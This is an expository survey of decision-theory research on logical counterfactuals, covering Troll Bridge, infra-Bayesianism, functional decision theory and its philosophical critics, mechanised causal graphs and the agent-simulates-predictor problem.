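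Staying is a reasonable decision for this agent. The bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and an agent that acts only on proofs in PA cannot prove that. But its certainty that crossing would yield −10 seems wrong. If PA is consistent, we would expect the agent to get 10 by crossing, or at least not to be sure of getting −10. The agent instead reasons as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

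Demski compares this to the smoking case, in which an EDT agent gives up a harmless pleasure because smoking would be a sign of the gene for cancer. Here, the agent avoids the bridge because crossing would be a sign of inconsistency. Both agents evaluate an action by adding it to what they know, as if they had observed it.

### Refusing a risk of any size

The proof-based agent can at least plead that it has no way to weigh a small risk. Demski's second agent has probabilities, and gives probability 1 to anything provable and 0 to anything refutable. It follows three rules:

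- If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses.
- If its probability of staying is 0, it stays.
- Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher conditional expected utility, and stays if there is a tie.

The first two rules are a probabilistic chicken rule. They keep the agent from being certain of its action, so the conditional expectations are always defined when it uses them. The troll now blows up the bridge if the first rule makes the agent cross. Sentence B is unchanged.

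1. Assume □B, and assume that the agent crosses.
2. The agent respects proofs, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It did not cross because crossing looked better.
3. The only other reason is that its probability of crossing was 0.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So □B → B, and by Löb's theorem the agent can prove B.

The agent now expects −10 from crossing and stays. A more sensible agent that thought there was a 1% chance it would cross for a dumb reason would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 and go. Demski's agent would stay even if the loss from an explosion were only 0.000001, because the proof makes it certain of the explosion, however low a probability it would otherwise have given to its own inconsistency. Changing how the agent breaks ties does not change this, since the troll can treat crossing on a tie as another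 dumb reason.

The same problem arises when the agent can learn from experience. In this version, it faces a new bridge each day and explores at random with a small probability. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or because its probability of crossing was 0. A proof that crossing on some day yields −10 would again rule out crossing by choice. The agent could then cross only for one of the two reasons that the troll punishes, so Löb's theorem applies as before.

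A logical inductor has not found this proof at first. Demski reports that it may cross for a long time, collecting 10 each day it crosses by choice. Then it finds the proof and stops crossing, despite its long record of success. *Troll Bridge* omits the derivation of this last result, so it is less secure than the other two. A commenter objected that an agent with limited time can prove only finitely many things, so Löb's theorem should not apply to it. Demski replied that Critch's bounded version of the theorem covers such agents, but he accepted that ensuring the agent finds the right proof requires extra assumptions.

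An agent that explores without reasoning about logic has a milder problem than the agents in Troll Bridge, which refuse to cross regardless of their initial beliefs. If the troll punishes exploration, an exploring agent that starts out pessimistic may never learn that it can cross safely, but one that starts out optimistic will cross by choice and keep doing so.

### The safeguard is the target

In each version, the troll responds to the feature that protects the agent from spurious proofs or untested beliefs.

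| Agent | Its safeguard | When the troll strikes | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-based | Searches from the best outcome down | It crosses and PA is inconsistent | Stays |
| Probabilistic | Takes any action it is certain not to take | The safeguard made it cross | Stays, however small the loss |
| Learning | Also explores at random | Either safeguard made it cross | Crosses for a long time, then stays |

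The chicken rule extends naturally to any action whose probability is below ε, and an agent that explores randomly takes every action with probability ε. All these safeguards ensure that the agent can compare its options by adding a second way to take an action, unrelated to whether the action is good. An agent that supposes it crosses then has to consider whether it does so because crossing is good or because of the safeguard.

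Removing the safeguards would let untested beliefs and spurious proofs mislead the agent again, and Demski considers spurious proofs much more common than trolls. He suggests that a full account of logical counterfactuals might replace the safeguards, but the troll can also defeat some proposed accounts, including the one based on proof length.

### Is it sane to refuse?

Some readers saw nothing wrong with the agent's reasoning. One argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved its own consistency, which means it is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Others were willing to accept that the agent's action controls whether PA is consistent, in the sense that matters for its decision.

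Demski answered with the example of a chess player who sees that moving her queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. She thinks that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the remaining moves. She therefore expects to bungle them and doesn't move the queen. A commenter defended her reasoning, arguing that someone with good evidence that she is playing badly should avoid plans that need precise play. Demski accepted this but objected to a circular form of the argument, in which the move looks bad only because she expects to play badly after it, and she expects to play badly only because she has made a bad move.

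He came to think that the proof-based agent might be sane by this standard, because it never takes risks and has a reason independent of the circular proof to think that it would cross only if something had gone wrong. This defense doesn't apply to the probabilistic agent, which can take a calculated risk and is certain of an explosion only because of the circular proof.

Another commenter thought the mistake was that the agent reasons about itself as an outside observer would. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its reasoning has failed and expect an explosion. The agent needs a different supposition when it is deciding whether to cross. This seems right, but it requires the logical counterfactual that nobody has defined.

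Another suggestion was for the agent to stop thinking before it finds the harmful proof. But the proof is short and a reasoner's earliest beliefs are unreliable, so an agent that stops early enough to miss the proof may know too little to choose well. An agent could also treat proofs as slightly less than certain. Demski finds this unsatisfying because beliefs that follow logic more closely are better by the usual standards, yet here they would lead to a worse decision.

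Demski uses Troll Bridge to test definitions of "if I did otherwise". A general definition has to hold even in outlandish cases, so Troll Bridge can refute one even though trolls who inspect an agent's logic are rare. Their rarity is a good reason not to expect real machines to fail at bridges, and Demski agrees that the scenario is not high on his list of practical concerns. He also allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard a test for any theory to pass.

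### Counterfactuals as subjective beliefs

Demski proposed a solution in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). He calls the view behind EDT the inferential theory. On this view, an agent works out what would follow from an action by adding the action to what it knows and drawing conclusions. Nearly any version of this theory fails at Troll Bridge, because "crossing leads to an explosion" and "I cross" together imply an explosion.

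Eisenstat had favoured a subjective theory instead, in which counterfactuals are constrained in the same way as probabilities. The axioms of probability limit which sets of beliefs are coherent but do not determine what anyone should believe about the weather. Similarly, an agent has beliefs of the form C(x | a), meaning that x would be the case if it did a. These beliefs must agree with reality when the agent does a, so that C(x | a) and a together imply x, but they need not follow from anything the agent has proved about a. An agent can therefore prove that it will get −10 if it crosses and still believe that it would get 10. The step from "crossing is provably bad" to "the agent does not choose to cross" then fails, and so does the rest of the argument.

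This gives the agent a great deal of freedom, including to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and Demski thinks it is too much. He argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, someone can offer it a Dutch book, a set of bets that it will accept and that together are certain to lose money. Eisenstat came to agree. If they are right, EDT has the right expectations, although it fails at Troll Bridge.

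Demski's solution is that the two kinds of expectation should be equal in situations that actually arise, but the agent should not calculate one from the other. Suppose an agent values crossing at 10 and staying at 0 by both measures. Assume, as the Löbian argument does, that it has proved that crossing yields −10. Under that assumption, its conditional expectation for crossing drops to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. The agent acts on the counterfactual expectation, so it crosses because crossing looks good. The troll therefore leaves the bridge alone, and the agent gets 10. This means "provably −10" no longer implies "−10", so Löb's theorem does not apply and the proof does not exist. The conditional expectation therefore stays at 10 in reality, and the two expectations differ only under an assumption that turns out to be false.

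A troll could instead punish any agent whose two expectations differ in this way. Demski replied that such a troll punishes every agent that does not decide as EDT does, and EDT agents do not cross, so no agent can get across the bridge and the puzzle disappears. When a commenter objected that his agent would have to disregard a conclusive proof, Demski accepted this consequence of his solution, but noted that the agent would not have to disregard the proof if it never found it.

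The proposal gives no reason for the two expectations to agree. Demski illustrates the difficulty with a repeated Newcomb problem in which the opaque box may hold $10 and the other box holds $1. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box.

| Hypothesis | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| The choice does not affect the prediction | 10p | 10p + 1 |
| The prediction matches the choice | 10 | 1 |

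If p is ½, the first hypothesis gives values of $5 for taking one box and $6 for taking both, while the second correctly predicts what the agent will get from either choice. But if the first hypothesis is dominant at the start, it may stay dominant forever. Suppose the agent takes one box and gets $10. The first hypothesis now implies that taking both would have yielded $11, and nothing that happens later can test this claim, so a trader who bet that taking both would have yielded $1 never gets paid.

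With ordinary conditional bets, the market would return the stakes on the action not taken, and the second hypothesis would win. But ordinary conditional bets also respond to proofs, which brings back the Troll Bridge problem. Demski wants a type of bet that returns these stakes without responding to proofs, and he thinks an agent using it would probably still need the chicken rule. As of 2021, he had not constructed such a bet. He expected any version to remain updateful, so an agent using it would not pay in the counterfactual mugging.

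### Planning for the worst case

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, started from a different problem. An interview on AXRP (2021), an AI safety research podcast, introduces their framework, infra-Bayesianism, as a modification of Bayesian decision theory for cases where the true environment is too complicated to be among the agent's hypotheses, or where the environment can simulate what the agent will do later and treat the agent better or worse as a result.

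An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It can describe the parts of the world that the agent understands and leave the rest open. The agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility across the distributions in the set.

To handle predictors, Kosoy and Appel add a fictional rule that the agent receives an infinite reward if a prediction turns out to be false. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the predictor may expect the agent to take one box or two. If the agent takes one box, it gets $1,000,000 if the predictor expected one and an infinite reward if the predictor expected two, so the worst case is $1,000,000. If it takes both, the worst case is $1,000. The agent takes one box because its worst case is better, without considering what the choice causes or what it is evidence for.

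An agent using the same method also pays in the counterfactual mugging. If its policy is to pay, the worst case is that Omega expects this, which is worth $45. If its policy is to refuse, the worst case is worth $0. Kosoy and Appel also devised a rule for updating on observations that keeps track of what the policy earns in the branches the agent has ruled out. They proved that an agent using this rule will still want to follow its original plan after seeing heads.

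The device works only if false predictions have some chance of being exposed. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 when it sees the million. In the worst case, she wrongly expects the agent to take everything and leaves the large box empty. The agent then never sees the million, so it can never show that she was wrong, and a policy of leaving the $1,000 gets no credit.

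In the discussion below *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Kosoy said that an agent can learn to do as well as its best hypothesis predicts if there are finitely many hypotheses and the world resets after each episode. The agent can treat each hypothesis as a slot machine and use a standard algorithm for choosing among them. More generally, she thought it clear that an agent can learn if no mistake is irreversible. The conditions for learning in richer settings remained open. She hoped for practical algorithms with similar guarantees, but said that even in the Bayesian case these existed only for very limited classes of hypotheses, such as environments with few states.

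None of these results settles Troll Bridge. The Löbian argument works on agents that give probability 1 to what they have proved, and infra-Bayesian agents have no rule that requires this. Kosoy asked for an example in which such an agent does badly because it lacks this rule, and Demski had none. He thought it quite plausible that an infra-Bayesian learner would cross, because it would discard any hypothesis that kept it off the bridge. But he thought its success would not explain how an agent that reasons logically should think about crossing. Kosoy suggested studying the problem in a version of her framework that includes provability, but did not know what the result would be.

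## 2017–2023: Functional decision theory and the dispute over impossible suppositions

Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT for an agent that already has a description of what would change if its program returned something else. FDT does not compute these logical counterfactuals from proofs or market prices, which makes the definition short and easy to apply. Most of the dispute since 2017 concerns whether anyone could supply the description, and whether an agent should act on it.

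### Setting the output of a function

Subjunctive dependence links two calculators that work out the same sum, wherever they are. Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as one kind of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down whatever a calculator shows would write a different number if the calculator showed a different number. Yudkowsky and Soares do not count coincidences. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the one in Paris had been green.

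An EDT agent conditions on its act, and a CDT agent sets its act in a causal graph. An FDT agent instead sets the output of its decision function:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

P is the agent's probability distribution, x is the agent's observation, V is the agent's payoff, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The "do" stands for the same graph surgery that CDT and TDT use. FDT(P, G, x) is the action the agent takes on the left of the equation, but on the right it is the name of a node in G that represents the output of the agent's own function. The quine construction makes this self-reference possible.

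TDT also set an output node, but a TDT agent first revised its probabilities on what it had seen. An FDT agent leaves P alone and uses x only to choose which node to set. Take the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the predictor responds to what the agent would do on seeing both full. The graph has one node for the function's output on seeing a full box and another for its output on seeing an empty one. Suppose the agent takes the $1,000 whenever the large box is empty. If it sets the "full" node to leaving the $1,000, it expects

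0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

If it sets that node to taking both boxes, it expects

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

An FDT agent therefore leaves the $1,000, even when it can see the million. CDT and EDT agents condition on the large box being full and would take both boxes, so they usually find the large box empty.

### Death in Damascus

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) argues for FDT with a problem that Gibbard and Harper popularized in 1978. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he will come for him tomorrow. The man can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. He survives if he and Death are in different cities, and he values survival at $1,000. Death chose his city yesterday, based on a perfect prediction of the man's choice.

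Suppose the man follows CDT and is 90% sure that he will stay. Death is then 90% likely to be in Damascus, so staying is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899, which gives him a reason to flee. But once he expects to flee, Death is probably in Aleppo, and he has a reason to stay. James Joyce's version of CDT lets his beliefs settle where the two options are equally good, which is when he is 50.05% sure of staying and each option seems to be worth $499.50. He may then do either. He dies in both cases, and fleeing also costs him $1.

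The FDT agent's graph looks like this:

```
                      +--> agent's city --+
output of function ---|                   |--> outcome --> payoff
                      +--> Death's city --+
```

1. The agent sets the output to "stay". The change passes along both arrows and puts the agent and Death in Damascus. The agent dies and has spent nothing, so the payoff is $0.
2. It sets the output to "flee". Both are now in Aleppo, and the payoff is −$1.
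3. It prefers $0 and stays.

A CDT agent operates on the node for its own city, so Death's city keeps whatever probability it had before.

So far the CDT agent has lost at most a dollar, but the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a version in which its mistake is more expensive. Fleeing is free, and a stranger offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can predict whether the agent will buy the coin but not how it will land. An FDT agent values buying it at 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499 and anything else at $0, so it buys. A CDT agent calculates that at least one city always offers an even chance of survival for free, so it declines the coin and dies.

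Levinstein and Soares allow that some version of CDT might buy the coin, so they add a case in which every standard version does badly. The agent can now also climb Mount Olympus, where dying is worth $500 and surviving is worth −$1. Wherever Death is, both cities are worth more than the mountain, so a CDT agent rules the mountain out. An FDT agent climbs it because it recognizes that Death will be wherever it goes.

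EDT agents also stay in Damascus, buy the coin and climb the mountain, but they respond differently from FDT agents to a blackmail letter. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will refuse. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that the house is sound, so an EDT agent pays. An FDT agent's graph has no arrow from its output to the termites, so its output only determines in which case the letter arrives. An agent that would pay gets the letter when the house is sound and loses $1,000, while one that would refuse gets it when the house is infested and loses only what the termites would have cost it anyway. The FDT agent therefore refuses.

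### What someone has to supply

FDT's formula chooses one action for the present observation, as UDT 1.0 does, whereas UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they also prefer to choose policies, but use the simpler form because the difference matters only in certain multi-agent problems. The policy form of FDT differs from UDT 1.1 in how it models the agent acting differently. UDT 1.1 conditions on the policy and leaves the meaning of the conditional open, while FDT sets a node in a graph, which gives a definite answer once someone has drawn the graph.

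Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT with an operator that would revise P to represent a world in which a given mathematical sentence is true. They then admit that it isn't clear how to define such an operator, and instead give the agent a graph of subjunctive dependence as an input. A CDT agent also needs a graph, but Judea Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Nobody has an equivalent method for subjunctive dependence, which Yudkowsky and Soares call "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. Levinstein and Soares say that FDT still lacks theories of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms.

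FDT's answer can depend on how the causal graph is drawn, as it does in one of Levinstein and Soares's own cases, Joyce's Murder Lesion problem. An agent must decide whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a lesion that makes them more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake, so people with the lesion usually shoot and always miss. A miss is worth −30, a hit 10, and holding fire 0. A CDT agent can draw an arrow from the lesion to the act and calculate from there. An FDT agent can't draw one from the lesion to its function's output, because no lesion can change what a fixed function returns for given inputs. Levinstein and Soares therefore add a mechanism that sometimes overrides the function, and let the lesion affect that mechanism. The agent then considers only the cases in which its function controls the act. In those cases shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 =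 2 on average, which is more than 0, so the agent shoots. Filling in the story differently gives other graphs, and some of those give a different answer.

### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

Schwarz refereed the 2017 paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, and published parts of his report after the editors rejected the paper. His *On Functional Decision Theory* begins with the theory's advice, some of which he calls insane. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1 to keep a secret that would ruin you. An FDT agent refuses, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz says you should obviously pay, because you are already being blackmailed and avoiding that is no longer one of your options.

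How often an FDT agent would suffer for this depends on how the blackmailer chooses her targets. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the ruin costs $1,000,000, the price of silence is $1,000, and the blackmailer acts only if she predicts that the agent will pay. An agent that would pay always loses $1,000. One that would refuse is ruined only when she makes a mistake, so refusing is better if she mistakes a refuser for a payer less than 0.1% of the time. At Schwarz's price of $1, an FDT agent refuses only if such mistakes are rarer than one in a million, so its policy would almost never ruin it. That rarity doesn't help an agent that has already received the letter, which is the case Schwarz's objection is about.

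Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. If you compare agents that face the same choice, with the letter in hand or the million in view, the CDT agent does better. If you also count which choices each agent gets to face, the FDT agent often does better. An engineer might reasonably use the second measure, but Schwarz would still rather build a CDT agent with different motives. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer mutual ruin also refuses to pay, and one that cares about its twin cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both would still take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's Problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise in our world.

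This seems reasonable for people, who already have pride and sympathy. It is less convincing for programs, which others can copy and inspect. An agent with a taste for revenge will also accept losses to get revenge even when nobody has tried to predict its behavior.

### Why suppose something impossible?

Schwarz's more technical objection is that FDT does not need impossible suppositions. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses option *a* in this situation". Some possible agents do choose *a*, so this supposition is possible even when it is false.

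Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a theory of this type, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. Suppose the agent really uses the function d, and Newcomb's predictor predicts the output of d. If the agent imagines using another function f while the predictor still predicts d, the prediction doesn't change and the million doesn't appear. The agent would also have to imagine that everyone who predicts d does so as if d behaved like f, which is the impossible supposition again.

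Whether this reply works depends on where the prediction came from. If the predictor scanned the agent, she would have made a different prediction for a different kind of agent, and supposing this involves nothing impossible. The same is true of two copies installed from one file, if the agent supposes that the file was different. Schwarz's supposition fails for twins with no common origin, such as two species that separately arrive at the same decision theory. If one twin were a different kind of agent, the other, on the far side of the universe, would be just what it is now. Only the impossible supposition changes both. It is therefore needed in far fewer cases than Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind, and mostly not for copied software.

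In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek points out that the phrase "if my decision algorithm returned a" is ambiguous. It may be about whatever algorithm I would then be using, which makes it an ordinary supposition, or about the particular function I actually use, which makes it impossible. The sentence "the number of planets might have been nine" is ambiguous in the same way. It is true if it means that there might have been another planet, and false if it means that the number eight might have been nine. Kocurek argues that the ordinary reading already gives FDT's answers in Newcomb's problem, the smoking case and Death in Damascus.

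The two readings coincide if the agent is certain that it would use the same function whatever that function returned. Kocurek calls this assumption Counterfactual Robustness. People seldom know what algorithm they follow, so the assumption rarely applies to them. He thinks it may be reasonable for an artificial agent with access to its source code, the kind of agent FDT was designed for. But an agent can know what its code is without knowing what its code would have been if it had acted differently, so it can read its own code without having to accept the assumption.

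If the agent does make the assumption, it needs a way to reason about impossibilities, and Schwarz doubts that there is one. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they derive a contradiction and stop. If FDT agents reasoned like this, they would conclude that if FDT took both boxes, the opaque box would be empty, contain a million dollars, and contain a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians comfortably discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. But because those mathematicians don't know which, the example is of little help to an agent that has already worked out its output, though it does help one that is still uncertain.

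Schwarz also worries that an impossible supposition would break the laws of probability. If an agent remains certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that contradicts it, the agent is certain of some claims and also of the denial of what they imply. Kocurek replies that this confuses the agent's language with the language of the theorist who describes the agent. In its own language, the agent may treat "A and not A" as true while exploring a supposition. The theorist's "not" keeps its usual meaning, so the theorist can assign probability 1 to the agent's sentence and probability 0 to a real contradiction without breaking the laws of probability. On this view, supposing that a function returned something else means trying out a different interpretation of the words that describe it.

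This answers the worry about coherence, but deciding which interpretations to try is harder. In the 5-and-10 problem, one interpretation of "A returns 10" has U return 10 and another has it return 0. Kocurek says that an agent should consider only reasonable interpretations and that context determines which are reasonable, but he does not claim to have a complete theory. He also suggests that artificial agents could learn by trial and error which suppositions earn them the most. That might work for common situations, but an agent would learn little this way about an action it never takes.

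### How far the supposition spreads

If we suppose that a function returned a different output, we must suppose that it did so everywhere it is computed. Schwarz uses this against FDT in a case he calls Procreation. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values even a miserable existence. So if he follows FDT, he has children, whereas a CDT agent in his place would not and would be happier.

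The comparison is not quite even, because the happy CDT agent had a father who followed FDT. If the father had also followed CDT, the agent would not have been born. This resembles the problem that penalises anyone who acts as an FDT agent does, and again shows how hard it is to say which problems are fair. Still, the man's reasoning is strange, since he already knows that he exists.

The supposition can also change too little. The node in the formula stands for the function's output on the agent's exact P, G and x. A near-copy with slightly different memories has a different P, so a different node stands for its output. Critics have argued that FDT agents would defect against any realistic near-copy, because setting one node does not affect the other unless the graph contains an arrow between them. The 2017 paper itself separates nodes this way. In its version of the smoking case, the agent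 has one of two sets of preferences but does not know which. Each set has its own node, and setting one leaves the other's probabilities unchanged.

Elsewhere in the paper, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the opposite treatment. Ten FDT agents can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each voter gets $1,000,000 if all ten vote. Yudkowsky and Soares say each agent will vote because she knows the others reason as she does, though ten real voters would have different memories.

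Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma the near-copy would cooperate with probability r if the agent's function returned "cooperate", and with probability s if it returned "defect". With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 2r and defecting is worth 1 + 2s, so the agent should cooperate if r exceeds s by more than ½. The difference is 1 for an exact copy and may be 0 for a stranger. For a near-copy it is somewhere in between, and finding it would take the theory of similarity that Levinstein and Soares say does not exist yet.

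In 2019, William MacAskill asked the more basic question of when two physical processes compute the same function. Suppose one machine prints 1 whenever another prints 2, and 2 whenever the other prints 1, and the first machine's users read 1 as "cooperate". The machines compute the same function if the second machine's users read 2 as "cooperate", and opposite functions if they read it as "defect". How people read a symbol seems a poor basis for deciding whether a choice made in one place is also made in another. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they remain neutral about what computations are, and talk of a shared function only to simplify the exposition. Levinstein and Soares add that Death need not run a copy of anyone. He might look up the answer in an appointment book, and the entry would still depend on the agent's function if the book is reliable for the right reason. They contrast this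 with a predictor who expects blue-eyed people to take both boxes and is right 99% of the time. A blue-eyed FDT agent takes both boxes because it sees no dependence between its function and the prediction. These examples are persuasive, but they rely on a judgement about what depends on what, and don't answer MacAskill's question of what makes such a judgement true.

Even exact copies can cause trouble for the action-by-action form of FDT. Let two copies play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the row player's payoffs as before and the column player's half as large again. Each copy learns its role, so the two have different observations and therefore different nodes. The row player treats the column player's output as fixed and gains 1 by defecting. The column player reasons in the same way and gains 1.5. Both defect. Before they learned their roles, with even odds of each, they would have valued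 the possible policies like this:

| As row player | As column player | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 |
| Defect | Defect | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25 |

An agent using the action form would therefore want to replace it before the game. An agent using the policy form chooses the first row and avoids this problem, which is a good reason to treat the policy form as the official version of FDT. But if the column player's payoffs were three times the row player's, the second policy would have the highest average, and the row player would cooperate knowing that it would get nothing. Choosing policies also does not help with near-copies, because their policies are separate nodes too.

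### Doing without impossible worlds

Two other proposals abandon logical counterfactuals. Both concern a robot that reads its source code, takes action X, and later wants to say that it could have taken Y, even though its code always returns X.

One response is that there is no fact about what would have happened, only about what the robot did and saw. While the robot was still uncertain about its action, it could ask what would follow from each option together with everything it knew, and choose on that basis. Once it knows which action it took, conditionals about the other action are vacuous. Proof-based UDT works this way, so in the 5-and-10 problem a spurious proof may lead the agent to take the $5 unless it has something like the chicken rule. The Troll Bridge problem exploits that rule. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent adds each action to what it knows, including that the coin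 landed heads, and refuses to pay. The view also makes it hard for one agent to criticise another's choice, because an observer who already knows what the other agent did has no alternatives left to compare.

The other response is that if the robot had taken Y, its code would have been different, because its policy would have been different and no code produces two policies. It would therefore have read different code when it looked. On this view, what an agent learns about its own code depends on its whole policy, including what it does after learning it. This violates the usual assumption that an agent's observations depend only on its earlier actions, but it is not contradictory.

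An agent of this kind takes the $10. The spurious proof starts from the agent's code and shows that that code returns 5. When the agent considers taking the $10, it supposes that it has different code, so the proof does not apply and the agent needs no chicken rule. The agent also pays in the counterfactual mugging, because it compares whole policies.

The difficulty is deciding which other code to suppose. If the programmers had written different code, something earlier must have been different too, perhaps as far back as some random event. The most likely world in which a sensible program takes the $5 might differ from ours in many ways that have nothing to do with the two bills. If the choice repeats every day, the agent might consider a program that takes the $5 every tenth day. Programs with such an odd exception might mostly exist in worlds with unusual payoffs, some of them very high.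 An agent that compared those worlds with its own might imitate the exception and lose $5 every tenth day. One reply to this informal argument is that imagining a program with an exception is less strange than imagining, as ordinary logical counterfactuals require, that a program which maximizes money takes the smaller bill. But this reply treats the choice as a sign of what sort of program the agent is, which is how an EDT agent reasons when it gives up a harmless pleasure.

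A smaller edit is to suppose that the agent's code is the same except for its present action. This leaves the rest of the world unchanged, but it is the substitution discussed earlier, which can miss copies of the agent written in different code. A troll could also punish agents that cross the bridge only because of an inserted exception.

The accounts compare as follows:

| Account | What the agent supposes | 5-and-10 problem | Counterfactual mugging |
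|---|---|---|---|
| FDT | The function it computes returns a | Takes $10, if someone supplies the right graph | Pays |
| Kocurek's ordinary reading | Whatever algorithm it has returns a | Takes $10 | Pays only if it uses its prior |
| No fact about what would have happened | It does a, given all it knows | May take $5 without a chicken rule | Refuses |
| Code that varies with policy | It has some code that produces policy π | Takes $10 in a single choice | Pays |

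FDT does well in the first problem because its graph has an arrow from the agent's output to the payoff, so setting the output to 10 yields $10. The proof-based agent had to discover that connection and could be misled. In the second problem, FDT pays because P is the prior, in which tails keeps its probability of one half. Kocurek writes the formula with the agent's credal state in place of P and does not discuss the mugging. If that state includes having seen heads, no supposition about the agent's algorithm can change how the coin landed, and the agent refuses to pay. So the choice of supposition is separate from the choice of whether to update.

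### Separating the two choices

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) made that separation explicit. A mechanised causal graph gives each ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which determines how the ordinary variable responds to its inputs. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's decision rule, written D̃. In Newcomb's problem, the way the predictor makes her forecast and the act D both depend on D̃, which explains why the forecast and the act match even though no arrow connects them.

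Decision theories then differ in two ways. The agent can condition on its choice, set it in a graph of physical causes, or set it in a graph that also contains logical dependence. It can also choose D given its observations, or choose D̃ without using them. If U is the agent's utility, CDT evaluates E(U | do(D = d), observations), while FDT evaluates E(U | do(D̃ = d̃)) in a graph with logical dependence. Combining the three options with the two gives six theories. The last column below applies the same formulas to the counterfactual mugging, which the paper does not cover.

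| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with a copy | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both | Cooperates | Refuses |
| CDT | Both | Both | Defects | Refuses |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both | Cooperates | Refuses |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperates | Pays |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defects | Pays |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperates | Pays |

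Much of the controversy over FDT does not concern impossible suppositions. An updateless CDT agent also leaves the $1,000 beside a visible million, and it considers only physical causes, because the predictor examined its decision rule. Someone who objects to leaving visible money behind is therefore objecting to updatelessness, and the objection applies to the updateless forms of EDT and CDT too. Logical dependence matters in the dilemma with a copy, because in a graph of physical causes, setting the agent's own rule does not change the copy's rule, even though both came from the same source code.

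The scheme also keeps problems well defined when an agent would defy any forecast it sees. MacDermott and colleagues require forecasts to depend on the agent's decision rule rather than its decision, so a predictor can forecast what any agent would do on seeing a full box.

The six theories also differ in what an agent must learn before using them. An EDT agent could watch similar agents and record their choices and outcomes. A CDT agent could run an experiment that assigns actions to similar agents at random, as long as the predictor could not foresee the assignments. An updateless CDT agent would assign decision rules at random. No known experiment would reveal the effects of setting a logical variable, so FDT agents cannot learn what they need to know even in principle, at least until someone produces a formal theory of logical causality.

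MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless EDT as a practical substitute. It needs only observed correlations, and it seems to disagree with FDT only in problems that many philosophers consider badly defined, such as the smoking case. It also handles the termite letter correctly. Before the letter arrives, a rule of paying is no evidence about termites, so the agent considers only the $1,000 it would lose. But updateless EDT conditions on the agent's own rule, so it has the same gap as UDT once the agent has worked out which rule its code implements.

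## 2017–2025: How much to learn before committing

An updateless agent can lose by working out too much, even about someone else's behaviour. Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem that shows this. It is now known as Agent simulates predictor, and Slepnev presented it in *Example decision theory problem* (2011). The agent has much more computing power than the predictor and can run the predictor's entire program. The predictor can't run the agent's program, so she predicts the agent's choice by reasoning about its decision theory.

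The agent runs the predictor's program and finds out whether the opaque box is full. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more either way, so a UDT agent takes both. The predictor can follow this argument without a simulation, so she leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets only $1,000. With a slower computer, the agent could have treated her prediction as depending on its choice and won the million.

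UDT fails here even though the agent has observed nothing. A UDT agent sets aside its observations but still uses everything it can deduce, and the prediction follows from a program it already knows. Once the agent has deduced the prediction, the probability that the box is full is 0 or 1, and supposing a different action can't change it. In the counterfactual mugging, UDT keeps the probability of tails at one half after the agent sees heads, but it has no way to keep the prior probability of a fact the agent has calculated.

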